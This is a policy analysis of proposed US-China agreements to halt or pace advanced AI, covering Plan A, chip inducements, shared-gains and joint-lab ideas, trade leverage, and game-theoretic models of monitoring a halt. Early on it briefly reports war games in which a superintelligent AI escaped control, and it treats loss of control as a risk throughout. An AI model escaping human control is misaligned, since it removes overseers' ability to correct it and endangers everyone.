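The argument fails if Chinese leaders expect to win. If they put their chance of winning at 60 percent and see no danger of losing control, racing is worth 0.60 to China and the deal only 0.50. If the United States put China's chance at 20 percent, both countries would refuse the deal.

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably do believe that time is on their side, and that they don't take loss of control very seriously. As long as they hold both views, they are unlikely to want a deal. Kokotajlo expects at least one to change. More incidents like the July hacks could frighten them, or they could conclude that the American advantage in chips will keep them behind during the few years that matter. Since that interview, the essay in Qiushi has given some evidence that they are taking loss of control more seriously. The recent widening of the gap in chips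 gives them a reason to doubt that time is on their side, but no Chinese official has admitted that China is outmatched.

A critic of the plan argued the opposite in an online exchange with one of its authors. China is about eight months behind in models but leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. The critic was unsure whether the eight-month gap would grow or shrink, whether AI would advance fast enough to make it decisive, and whether Beijing would notice if it did. A rising and confident power might need a stronger reason than this to accept inspections on a scale with few precedents.

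The author conceded much of this. If China catches up, or doesn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the case for Chinese consent is much weaker. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the country that is falling behind has more to gain from one.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because it gives only one side at a time a reason to sign a treaty. When China is clearly losing, it explains why Beijing would sign but not why Washington would. Both would want a tie if neither knew who was ahead, or if both feared the race itself. Kokotajlo's evidence that this can happen comes from about 100 war games the group has run. In many of them, though not most, the players for the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, usually after a superintelligent AI had already escaped control. The players were not governments, and the group that designed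 the games wanted a deal. Still, the games suggest that fear of AI could lead both sides to negotiate, though perhaps too late.

### Friedman's dilemma

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues that no terms would satisfy both Washington and Beijing. Plan A offers China access to American methods, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which he sees as the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Inspections can't resolve this, because they only show whether a country is keeping its promises, not whether the promises are worth making.

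Kokotajlo answers that if Americans find the deal too generous, they can ask for more compute or something else in return. That works if each country gives up something it values less than the other does. The American lead in methods might qualify, since Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated American AI companies and already gets many of their secrets. The United States would lose little by publishing secrets that have already leaked. But China would also gain little from them, so it should have less reason to accept the deal.

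The companies would lose more than the government would. Planned Obsolescence, written by an employee of the AI evaluation organization METR, says full transparency would mean "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP". The United States would also have to give up "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead against China". The author likes the idea anyway, but expects a more limited system in which outside auditors examine each company's research.

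Under that compromise, auditors would keep what they saw confidential. They could still catch dangerous training, so much of the safety benefit would survive, but the recipes would stay secret and China would lose its main compensation. American negotiators under pressure from AI companies would probably try to weaken this part of the plan.

Friedman also doubts that Chinese leaders want a tie as much as Plan A assumes. They might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI inside an international system that exposed sensitive research, limited military work and restricted the Party's freedom of action. Chinese companies would lose less from publication than American ones, because they already release many of their models with detailed reports. The Chinese state could lose more, since Friedman thinks it is worst at independent audits and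 honest disclosure of military work. A country that valued its independence this highly might turn down a tie even if it expected to lose.

Friedman shows that a shared danger doesn't settle who gets what, and that the scenario assumes an American president willing to make concessions. This doesn't rule out an acceptable bargain. As the table suggests, how much each government would concede depends on how frightened it is, and in November both governments spoke of the danger more openly than they had when Plan A was written.

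Friedman would start smaller, with crisis hotlines, advance notice of large projects, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities and limited visits to civilian data centers. These steps require less of both countries, but they would not change the gap between them.

Since Plan A, Kokotajlo and his coauthors have moved toward a different starting point, suggesting in August that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then invite others to join. Kokotajlo argues that this would slow China as well, because so much Chinese progress copies American progress. One option is to make companies use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by a quarter to a half. Limits on American companies would partly meet CCTV's demand that the United States first prove its rules effective against its own companies.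 They would also give China part of its reward, slower American progress, before it had promised anything.

### Disputes without a procedure

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and watches everyone else's, with no global regulator. If one government dislikes what it sees, the authors write, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Kokotajlo imagines a Chinese company working on a new way for AI to learn on the job that Washington considers dangerous and Beijing considers safe. The two governments would argue, and the United States might threaten tariffs or new export controls. Destroying the other country's data centers would be a last resort.

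The critic in the online exchange called this half a deal, because states that put their economies at each other's mercy would first want to know how to settle disputes without resorting to destruction. The critic suspected that the plan omits a procedure because none would suit both sides. Any voting rule that Washington liked would tend to alarm Beijing, and neither would want third countries to cast the deciding vote.

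The author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present race. That may be true, but China still wouldn't know what it was signing. In unstructured bargaining, the country with more leverage outside the treaty tends to get its way, and the United States controls the best chips.

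Which side a deadlock favored would also depend on when it happened. If the two governments couldn't agree to restart training in 2030, the United States would keep its lead. If they couldn't agree to raise the ceiling in 2034, after Chinese companies had reached it, neither side would have a lead in models. China would therefore want the first few increases written into the agreement before it signed.

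### If the deal breaks down

Compute would keep growing under Plan A, so if the deal collapsed, the race could restart with many times more chips than before. To prevent that, Plan A would make both countries able to destroy the data centers built after the deal. China would build its new ones in Canada, within easy reach of American forces, and the United States would build in Mongolia. If one country moved to seize the other's sites, the owner would presumably destroy its own chips to keep its rival from getting them. New chips could also require a code from the rival country at regular intervals to keep working. Plan A calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War nuclear standoff.

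If the deal collapsed and the new data centers were destroyed, each country would be left with roughly its old chips, and China with something like its old disadvantage. At the agreed shares, the United States would lose 21 billion H100-equivalents in 2034 and China 12 billion, but the American advantage in chips could go from less than two to one back toward seven to one. China would keep the published methods, so the United States would not regain its lead in research. Beijing therefore has a reason to keep the deal alive, and Washington has a reason to hesitate before publishing anything.

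The threat may not be stable. The critic worried that a country whose economy depended less on AI might destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage. The United States would have more to fear from this because it would have more compute to lose. Friedman compares the data centers to hostages and thinks a false alarm could prompt a government to attack first. The researcher Tom Davidson raised the opposite danger, that a government might cheat because it didn't believe its rival would wreck both economies in response. Kokotajlo accepts that a country might get away with moderately dangerous research this way, but expects the others to act if they feared for their survival.

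Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centers but let methods improve, so that if the agreement collapsed, both countries would have fewer chips to race with. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable variant. It would be worse for China, though, because a ban on new data centers would keep the ratio of American to Chinese chips near seven to one, and better methods would make both countries' chips more productive without changing that ratio.

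The authors do not expect Plan A to happen. According to Hamamoto, five of them put its chances at 3 to 15 percent, and all five consider an uncontrolled race most likely, at 25 to 50 percent. 80,000 Hours gives a somewhat higher 5 to 20 percent, but for Plan A "or something like it". Friedman reports that the authors' analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that figure applies to a deal already in force, the chance that Plan A both happens and works for a decade is about 1.6 to 8 percent. China would receive the American research near the start of that decade, but the United States would not know until the end whether the restraint it got in return would last.

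## Chips, shared gains and trade pressure as inducements

Plan A would compensate China with research methods, which the United States could not take back if the deal collapsed. Washington could instead offer, or threaten to withhold, something it controls more closely, such as chips. A trailing state will sign a halt if it expects to do better inside the agreement than outside. Chips, a promised share of later gains and a joint laboratory would make signing more attractive, and trade pressure would make it harder to refuse.

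| Inducement | Effect on China | Main doubt about credibility | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip access | More compute soon, but dependence on American suppliers | Deliveries can stop at any time | Part of its lead in compute |
| A guaranteed share of later gains | Insurance against losing everything | The winner could refuse to pay | Nothing now, perhaps a great deal later |
| A joint laboratory | Equal models and about half the compute to run them | Either country could run a better laboratory in secret | Its lead in models and much of its compute |
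| Pressure | Losses if it refuses | China can retaliate | Sales to China and secure supplies of minerals |

### The H200 episode

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Events in the following year are the best evidence so far on whether chips would work as an inducement.

The H200 was no longer Nvidia's top chip, but it was better than any chip China could make. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* says it has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, and reports that Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those orders would have roughly doubled the compute China held at the end of 2025. On the figures for that date, the American lead would have fallen from about eight times China's compute to about four times.

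Almost none of this happened. In July 2026 Washington was licensing more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, after Beijing began to grant import licenses case by case. Each company's American license covered up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

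Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, or 4 percent of the reported orders. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them.

Nvidia itself decided to stop, though it did so a day after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese use of American chips abroad. Washington does not seem to have withdrawn its permission. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still listed rolling back the H200 licenses as something a tougher American policy might include.

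### Why Beijing turned chips away

Chinese companies wanted the H200 more than their government did. Purchases by companies such as ByteDance could take sales from Huawei, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted at the outset that Beijing had signaled it would make customers keep using Huawei products and let foreign chips fill only the gaps. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, even though Nvidia's are better.

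That is a serious problem for using chips as an inducement, because the Chinese government, not ByteDance, would negotiate a halt. Beijing is trying to escape its dependence on American chips, though some American officials hoped that sales would prolong it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted from the start that China would stay "hooked", calling the idea contrary to everything known about Beijing's drive for self-reliance (CNAS 2025).

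Still, the episode doesn't prove that China would refuse chips offered as part of a treaty. Nobody asked China for anything in return. Trump had already won a trade truce from Xi in October 2025 without offering chips, and the Carnegie Endowment could find nothing that China gave for the chips he offered six weeks later. The terms were also poor, since the chips were a generation old and the US government charged a 25 percent tariff on each sale.

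Chinese labs had alternatives too. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Some of that training may have taken place in rented data centers abroad. Labs that can rent better chips in Malaysia have less use for H200s in Hong Kong. If the November rules stop Chinese labs from renting chips abroad, legal access to chips will be worth more to China than it was in August.

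### Whether China could rely on American chips

The supply of H200s lasted about three months and ended for reasons unrelated to anything China had done. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had arranged the sales between them. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council later pushed through the new rules.

Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes a wider change behind this, from the Biden administration's published rules to its successor's preference for individual deals. The Biden rules restricted chips through hundreds of pages of thresholds, which were cumbersome but let companies and allies plan. China may find a strict but stable rule easier to accept than a generous deal that depends on who has influence with the president.

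A treaty could promise fixed quantities of chips on fixed dates, but a later US administration could still stop deliveries. China could ask for most of the chips in advance. Early delivery would move the risk to the United States, which could not get the chips back if China left the agreement. More chips would also shorten the time China needed to catch up or break out of the agreement.

Renting is a compromise in which Chinese companies would use American chips in data centers that American cloud companies run. The United States could monitor how the chips were used and cut off access after a violation, which makes renting a safer inducement for a halt than selling. But renting also gives China the least independence, and Beijing would presumably treat rented chips as it treated the H200, as a way to fill gaps.

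### What chip access would cost the American lead

Rhodium Group compares two American policies to estimate how much chip policy could change the gap. In one, Washington makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table shows American compute as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese companies.

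| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals and rented compute | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese production grows slowly, access to American compute would improve China's relative position in 2030 by a factor of 3.4 (17 divided by 5). If it grows fast, the factor is only 1.7. So the offer is worth most to China, and requires the largest concession from the United States, if Huawei fails. Chinese planners should want the offer badly if they doubt Huawei, but will see little value in it if they trust the company. However, Beijing's conduct in 2026 suggests that it would accept weaker AI for a few years to give Huawei customers.

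American officials could try to limit what they give up by pegging the quality of exported chips to that of Chinese ones, as AI Frontiers proposes, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in compute. This may be sensible trade policy, but it would be self-defeating as an inducement to halt. China would get more chips, but its compute relative to America's would never improve, which is the lock-in it objects to.

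### A guaranteed share of later gains

Another approach would let the United States keep its lead and compensate China for accepting it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the two countries could agree, before either has superintelligence, that whichever develops it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both should prefer such a deal because a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of getting all of them.

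The two are equal on average, so the argument depends on risk aversion. Someone is risk-averse about resources if each extra unit matters less than the one before. A country with nothing gains far more from its first 20 percent than a country with 80 percent gains from the last 20.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) puts numbers on this. Suppose the winner of a race ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Suppose also that each country cares about the logarithm of what it has, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. If a country has a chance p of winning, the race is worth as much to it as a certain amount C, where

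C = 10,000^p × 1^(1 − p) = 10,000^p.

At even odds C is 100 units. An equal division would give each country 5,000, fifty times as much.

If China's chance is only 20 percent, the race is worth about 6 units to China and 1,585 to the United States. Any division that gives each country more than that leaves both better off, even one that gives China 2,000 units, or 20 percent of the total. The amounts change a lot with the degree of risk aversion. Economists measure this with an index on which 0 means that a country cares only about the average outcome and 1 is the logarithmic case. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4.

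| Index of risk aversion | Least China would accept, out of 10,000 | Least the United States would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,001 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 433 | 6,432 |
| 1 | 6 | 1,585 |
| 1.4 | 2 | 44 |

With no risk aversion, the two demands add up to slightly more than 10,000, so no deal is possible. Even moderate risk aversion leaves plenty to divide. Forethought calculates that in the logarithmic case, the leader would accept an equal split until its chance of winning reached about 92 percent. This result is more hopeful than the earlier calculation for Plan A, in which the United States preferred a tie only if it feared losing control of AI. That calculation valued a tie at exactly half a victory, which assumes no risk aversion.

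The table also assumes that the loser of a race is almost wiped out. If the loser would keep 1,000 units instead of 1, then in the logarithmic case China would want at least 1,585 units and the United States at least 6,310. A 20 percent share would still satisfy both, but with much less to spare. Leaders who doubt that AI could bring total victory therefore have less reason to accept a deal that protects them from total defeat.

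The index of 1.4 describes how people feel about their own money, and governments may feel differently about power, which is partly relative. A country with 20 percent of the world's resources might be very rich and still unable to refuse the demands of a rival with 80 percent. A guaranteed 20 percent would put China second, a serious drawback for its leaders if they care mainly about rank. If they cared only about being first, they would prefer a 20 percent chance of winning to a guaranteed 20 percent share.

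### Whether the winner would pay

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has a selfish reason to share. A promise to share insures both countries until the race is decided, after which keeping it only hurts the winner. Countries keep many treaties because they fear sanctions or a bad reputation, but Forethought points out that such penalties mean little to a state that can dominate everyone else.

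Forethought's main remedy is to prevent either state from reaching that position. The two would grow in proportion and answer small violations with small retaliation, so that neither gained by cheating. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future to keep cooperating. Forethought also considers AI systems built to enforce the terms even against their own makers, though nobody has tested such a system between rival governments.

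A promise to share the gains is hard to combine with a large American lead. China can believe the promise if the United States is not strong enough to break it, but if the United States has a lasting lead that China must be compensated for, it may well be strong enough. To make the promise safe, China would have to ask for near-equality, which would also leave it with less need for the promise.

A halt would help the United States and China reach a sharing agreement, because nobody would win the race to superintelligence while it lasted. Both countries would stay uncertain about the outcome and have years to work out enforcement. The agreement could also settle what happens when the halt ends, which the Statement on Superintelligence leaves open. If the United States resumed with more chips and better models, China would at least have an agreed claim on the results, though it would receive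 nothing during the halt.

Smaller and more regular payments would be easier to trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which China threatens war unless American AI development slows. The two countries sign an agreement under which China mostly monitors the United States, which has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China might also get the previous generation of American models, or a direct share of the proceeds of American growth.

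Chinese models are already within six to nine months of American ones, so a previous-generation American model might be little better than what China has. Money would be more useful. If the United States paid every year, as richer countries pay poorer ones under the ozone treaty, China could stop cooperating as soon as a payment failed to arrive. The United States would give up a known sum each year instead of an unknown share of future gains. But Congress would have to approve payments to a country that many of its members regard as the main American rival.

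### A joint laboratory

China would not need to trust an American promise to share superintelligence if both countries built advanced AI in the same place. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), a commentary carried by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. For example, OpenAI and DeepSeek would become "OpenSeek".

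They call AI disarmament "a nonstarter" because a country that gives up advanced AI also loses the cures, inventions and wealth the same models would have produced, whereas one that gives up nuclear missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals. But a model is software that anyone can copy at almost no cost, so the leader could let its rival catch up at once by handing over a copy.

A simple promise to exchange models would fail because either country could share an inferior version and keep a better one. The proposed joint laboratory is meant to prevent this. Both governments would direct their AI investment into it, and it would hire the best researchers from both countries and assemble the world's largest stock of compute. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would then divide the compute for running these versions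 about equally, since a model is worth far less to a country that can run only a few copies.

This would give China more than any of the other inducements. The two countries have received roughly 82 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, so an equal division would leave each with about 41 percent. China's share would roughly quadruple, while the United States would give up more than two fifths of its share. Plan A's split of 35 to 20 looks more cautious.

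The equal division also shows that sharing costs more than the argument about copying suggests. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but chips can't be copied, and a company that gives its best model to a rival loses the sales that paid for it.

The plan would work only if the joint laboratory stayed ahead of every other. Goldstein and Salib expect its money and talent to keep it there. But private companies pay for most American AI development, so the US government would have to outspend them, absorb them or restrict them. A secret national laboratory would be a bigger threat, because it could use everything the joint laboratory learned and add discoveries of its own. The country with more chips outside the project would be best able to run such a laboratory, so China would still need inspections of American data centers.

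The proposal also differs from a halt because the joint laboratory would keep building more powerful AI, probably up to superintelligence, though with less pressure to cut corners. If nobody can yet build superintelligence safely, having two countries build it together helps little. The laboratory might fit better at the end of a halt, as the only project allowed to resume, which would remove the head start the United States would otherwise have.

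The objection to disarmament also does not apply equally to every halt. It is strong against MIRI's draft, which would stop the training of models as good as today's, but weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave most of the civilian benefits of ordinary AI available. Goldstein and Salib could reply that the greatest benefits would come from the systems this ban would forbid.

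### The threat of throttling

Eighteen months later, in October 2026, Salib and Goldstein turned from sharing gains to applying pressure. They argue that since China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual one. Such a threat works by making it worse for China to refuse a deal, so the deal itself doesn't have to get any better.

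In the calculation for Plan A, Chinese leaders would refuse a tie if they saw no danger of losing control and put their chance of winning at 60 percent. If throttling cut that chance to 30 percent, racing would be worth 0.30 to them and a tie 0.50, so they should accept the tie.

But the same threat makes racing more attractive to the United States, because its chance of winning would rise to 70 percent. If the United States could cripple China, it might prefer to do so and win. China would therefore have to believe that the United States wanted the agreement more than victory, which is plausible only if American leaders are afraid of what they are building.

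Chips are the most obvious thing to restrict. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict enforcement, the American advantage in compute doubles to twelve to one in 2027. If Chinese production then grew fast, the advantage would shrink to five to one by 2030, so the threat of restricting chips may be strongest over the next year or two.

The United States can no longer threaten to apply much of this pressure, because it is already applying it. The November rules require licenses for chips bound for five countries, most of them in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion to China is high. They also restrict Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. Washington could still offer to lift these controls in return for a halt, but this would work only if China believed they would be lifted. China might doubt it, because the people who wrote the controls also want them for other reasons,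 including preserving the American lead.

Washington has other measures it has not used. For example, American and allied companies still service chipmaking equipment in China. Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* that this work is speeding up China's development of its own lithography machines, which are not yet ready for production. Chiu also argues that Washington could respond under its existing rules. A threat to end servicing would worry Chinese chipmakers more than another ban on chips that Beijing discourages them from buying.

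Tariffs have a poorer record. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that Washington's repeated 90-day pauses were making its threats less credible.

Throttling would be expensive for Americans too. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rules alone to cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, although Kress says demand elsewhere will make up for it.

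China might also sign a halt under pressure without much commitment to it. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* favors combining talks with maximum pressure, but sees little willingness in China to make and keep serious promises on AI safety. If that is right, a halt that China signed under threat would depend almost entirely on inspections. It would also confirm the suspicion, common among Chinese commentators in September, that Americans use AI safety to contain China.

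### China's leverage in rare earths

China can also restrict trade. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which manufacturers need for strong magnets, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a license for each sale of seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

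In October 2025 Beijing extended its controls to more metals and to foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. After talks with Washington, it suspended these additions for a year. The suspension also covers controls on industrial diamonds and some battery technology, but not the April licensing system, which has stayed in force throughout. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension was due to expire, Beijing extended it by two months. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) links the extension to negotiations on a broader trade deal.

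There is good evidence that this leverage has worked. Bresnick writes that Beijing's controls "spooked" the Trump administration into a détente on technology. By the end of 2025, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. This gave China reason to doubt that the administration would restrict trade over AI.

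The events of November point the other way. Washington issued the toughest technology controls of Trump's second term a few days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China could have retaliated by restricting other minerals, including gallium, germanium and antimony. It banned their export to the United States in 2024 but has allowed it since November 2025. Instead of retaliating, China announced on November 24 that the ban would stay suspended, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Zhou Mi, a commentator who had criticized the American slowdown proposals in September, called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

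The new suspension lasts only two months, compared with a year for the previous one, so it is weak evidence of goodwill. It expires on January 27, 2027, less than three weeks after the rare earths suspension. By renewing both briefly, Beijing avoided a dispute in November but can still start one in January. It also kept its ban on sales to American military users. Rhodium Group still expects fear of Chinese retaliation to stop the United States from committing fully to strict controls.

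The two kinds of pressure also work at different speeds. If the United States cut off chips, Chinese companies would keep the ones they had and fall further behind over several years as American companies bought more. A shortage of magnets could stop a factory as soon as its stocks ran out. China might well hold out longer in a short confrontation, but over several years the chip controls would do more damage, unless Huawei caught up first. An American threat to restrict chips is therefore more convincing if the United States has already built up stocks of minerals or found other suppliers.

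China's leverage could also make some American promises easier to believe. China's main worry about chips as an inducement is that Washington could stop supplying them. If a treaty tied chip deliveries to mineral exports, China could respond to a cutoff the same week by withholding export licenses for dysprosium. American manufacturers that need dysprosium would therefore have a stake in the chips arriving on time.

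## Models of a trailing state's choice

Two formal studies from 2026 model whether a leader and a trailing state would both stop developing advanced AI if each considered only its own interests. In both models, they would under some conditions. However, both models assume that a halt leaves each country's chances of ending up in control the same as in a race, which contradicts the lock-in objection. Changing that one assumption in the formulas gives a rough idea of how much power a trailing state would give up for safety.

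### Catch-up time after the leader halts

The economist Li Gan built the more detailed of the two models in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In it, the trailing state advances through its own research, which adds *a* units of capability a month, and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

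Suppose the leader halts alone when the gap is G₀. The gap G then shrinks by a + δG a month:

dG/dt = −a − δG

The solution is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. The trailing state draws level when G reaches zero, which happens after

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a.

T* is the catch-up time. The ratio u compares diffusion with the trailing state's own research at the moment of the halt.

If both countries advance at the same speed before the halt, the trailing state covers a + δG₀ per month, so its lag is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. The catch-up time divided by this lag is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, which is close to 1 with very little diffusion and reaches 2 when u is about 3.9. A six-month lead therefore lasts 12 months after a halt if the trailing state had been getting about 80 percent of its progress from the leader.

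For example, suppose a is 1 unit a month, δ is 13.3 percent a month and the gap is 29.5 units. The trailing state closes about 20 units in the first six months after the halt, but takes another six months to close the last nine because there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks.

The six- and 12-month figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which put the American lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan inferred, rather than measured, how much diffusion would make these figures consistent. Diffusion would have to account for 94 percent of Chinese progress if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. The full version of the model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives 81 percent for a six-month lead. All three percentages depend on the guess that China would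 need about a year to catch up.

### How growing compute shortens the response time

If both countries halt, the gap between their models stays the same. But Gan assumes that they keep building data centers and that compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A trailing state that secretly resumed development would start from the same models whenever it did so, but it would have more chips if it waited.

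| Months since the halt began | Catch-up time after a breakout, in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

Two years into a halt, the leader would have less than half as much time to discover a breakout and respond as it had at the start, even though its visible lead had not changed. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret program would be in time at the start of the halt but too late a year into it. The time available would shrink less under a treaty that capped chip production, as MIRI's draft could.

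### Payoffs and monitoring

Gan then asks whether each country would accept a 36-month halt and keep to it. Gan assumes that each country values survival, apart from power, at 1 and complete control over advanced AI at 4. In a race, each expects half the control. The risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if both race, 20 percent if one advances alone and 10 percent if both halt. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and halting subtracts 0.2.

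| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a mutual halt to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

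Inspections change this if they catch a breakout early enough for the other country to restart, which returns both to a race. Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make against a country that was cheating. Let w be the response window, the number of months in which a finding would still be useful, and k the cost of each unit of monitoring to each country. Write H for the payoff from a halt, B for a successful breakout and R for a race. An agreement can hold if some m satisfies

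ln[(B − R)/(H − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (H − R)/k

for both countries. The left side is the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable. The right side is the most a country will pay before it prefers to race.

Gan sets k at 27. Monitoring must then be at least 0.383/w to deter a breakout, where w is the window in months, but no more than 0.0556. Both limits can be met only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The trailing state's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the halt. After that, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would exceed both countries' gains from the halt.

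Deterring cheating takes little monitoring. At the start of the halt, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout within 12 months, because a country would lose far more by being caught than it would gain by succeeding. But a government might find it hard to accept a 68 percent chance that a rival's breakout would succeed, even if the rival had no reason to try. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would require a detection rate of 0.19 per month, over three times the rate either country would pay for.

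The 18.9-month limit is illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart its program, the limit would fall to month 10.9. Gan also shows that if both countries did the same amount of safety research during the halt, and inspectors confirmed it, the lower risk would make cooperation worth more and extend the limit to month 25.5.

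Gan also treats the leader as having lost its position once the trailing state passes it, which may overstate the danger of a breakout. In the simulation, a trailing state that cheated from the first day would overtake the halted leader but still reach the most advanced level second, because the leader would restart after 36 months and advance faster. The limit therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it in a conflict.

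### Relaxing the assumption about control

In Gan's model, each country has half the control under a halt, the same as in a race, so the trailing state gives up no control by joining the halt.

If the halt leaves the trailing state a share q of control instead of one half, the halt is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4q) − 0.2, or 0.7 + 3.6q, to that state before monitoring costs. A race is still worth 1.0, so the trailing state gains by joining the halt if q is above about 0.08, or one twelfth. Such a small share is enough because the halt cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40 percent to 10 percent and saves most of the development cost.

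A government that saw less danger would want a much larger share to accept a halt. If it put the risk at 10 percent in a race and 2 percent under a halt, it would want a share of at least 0.29. Part of its gain from a halt would still be lower development costs, which a government that regards AI as an investment may not count as a gain. If racing and halting both cost 0.2, the required share rises to 0.44, close to the half it expects from a race.

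The answer also depends on how well the trailing state expects to do in the race.

| Belief about danger and cost | Expects 20 percent of control in a race | Expects 50 percent | Expects 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 40 percent racing, 10 percent halted; racing costs more | Any share | 8 percent | 15 percent |
| Risk 10 percent racing, 2 percent halted; racing costs more | 1 percent | 29 percent | 38 percent |
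| Risk 10 percent racing, 2 percent halted; equal costs | 16 percent | 44 percent | 53 percent |

Each entry in the table is the smallest share of control under a halt that would make joining worthwhile for the trailing state. If control were proportional to compute, today's seven-to-one ratio would give China about 12 percent of the two countries' total. China would accept that if it thought the danger great and expected an even race, but would refuse if it thought the danger small. Plan A's division of compute would give China about 36 percent. In the middle row, that is enough for a China that expected an even race but slightly too little for one that expected to win.

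If monitoring costs are ignored, lock-in mainly deters a state that thinks the danger is small. Monitoring costs weaken this result, because a country with a poor position under the halt has more to gain by cheating and needs closer monitoring. With Gan's monitoring cost and the larger risks, the trailing state's share must be at least 0.43 for the agreement to hold even at the start.

| Price of monitoring | Smallest share that supports an agreement |
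|---|---|
| Gan's price | 43 percent |
| Half that price | 35 percent |
| A tenth of that price | 19 percent |
| Free | 8 percent |

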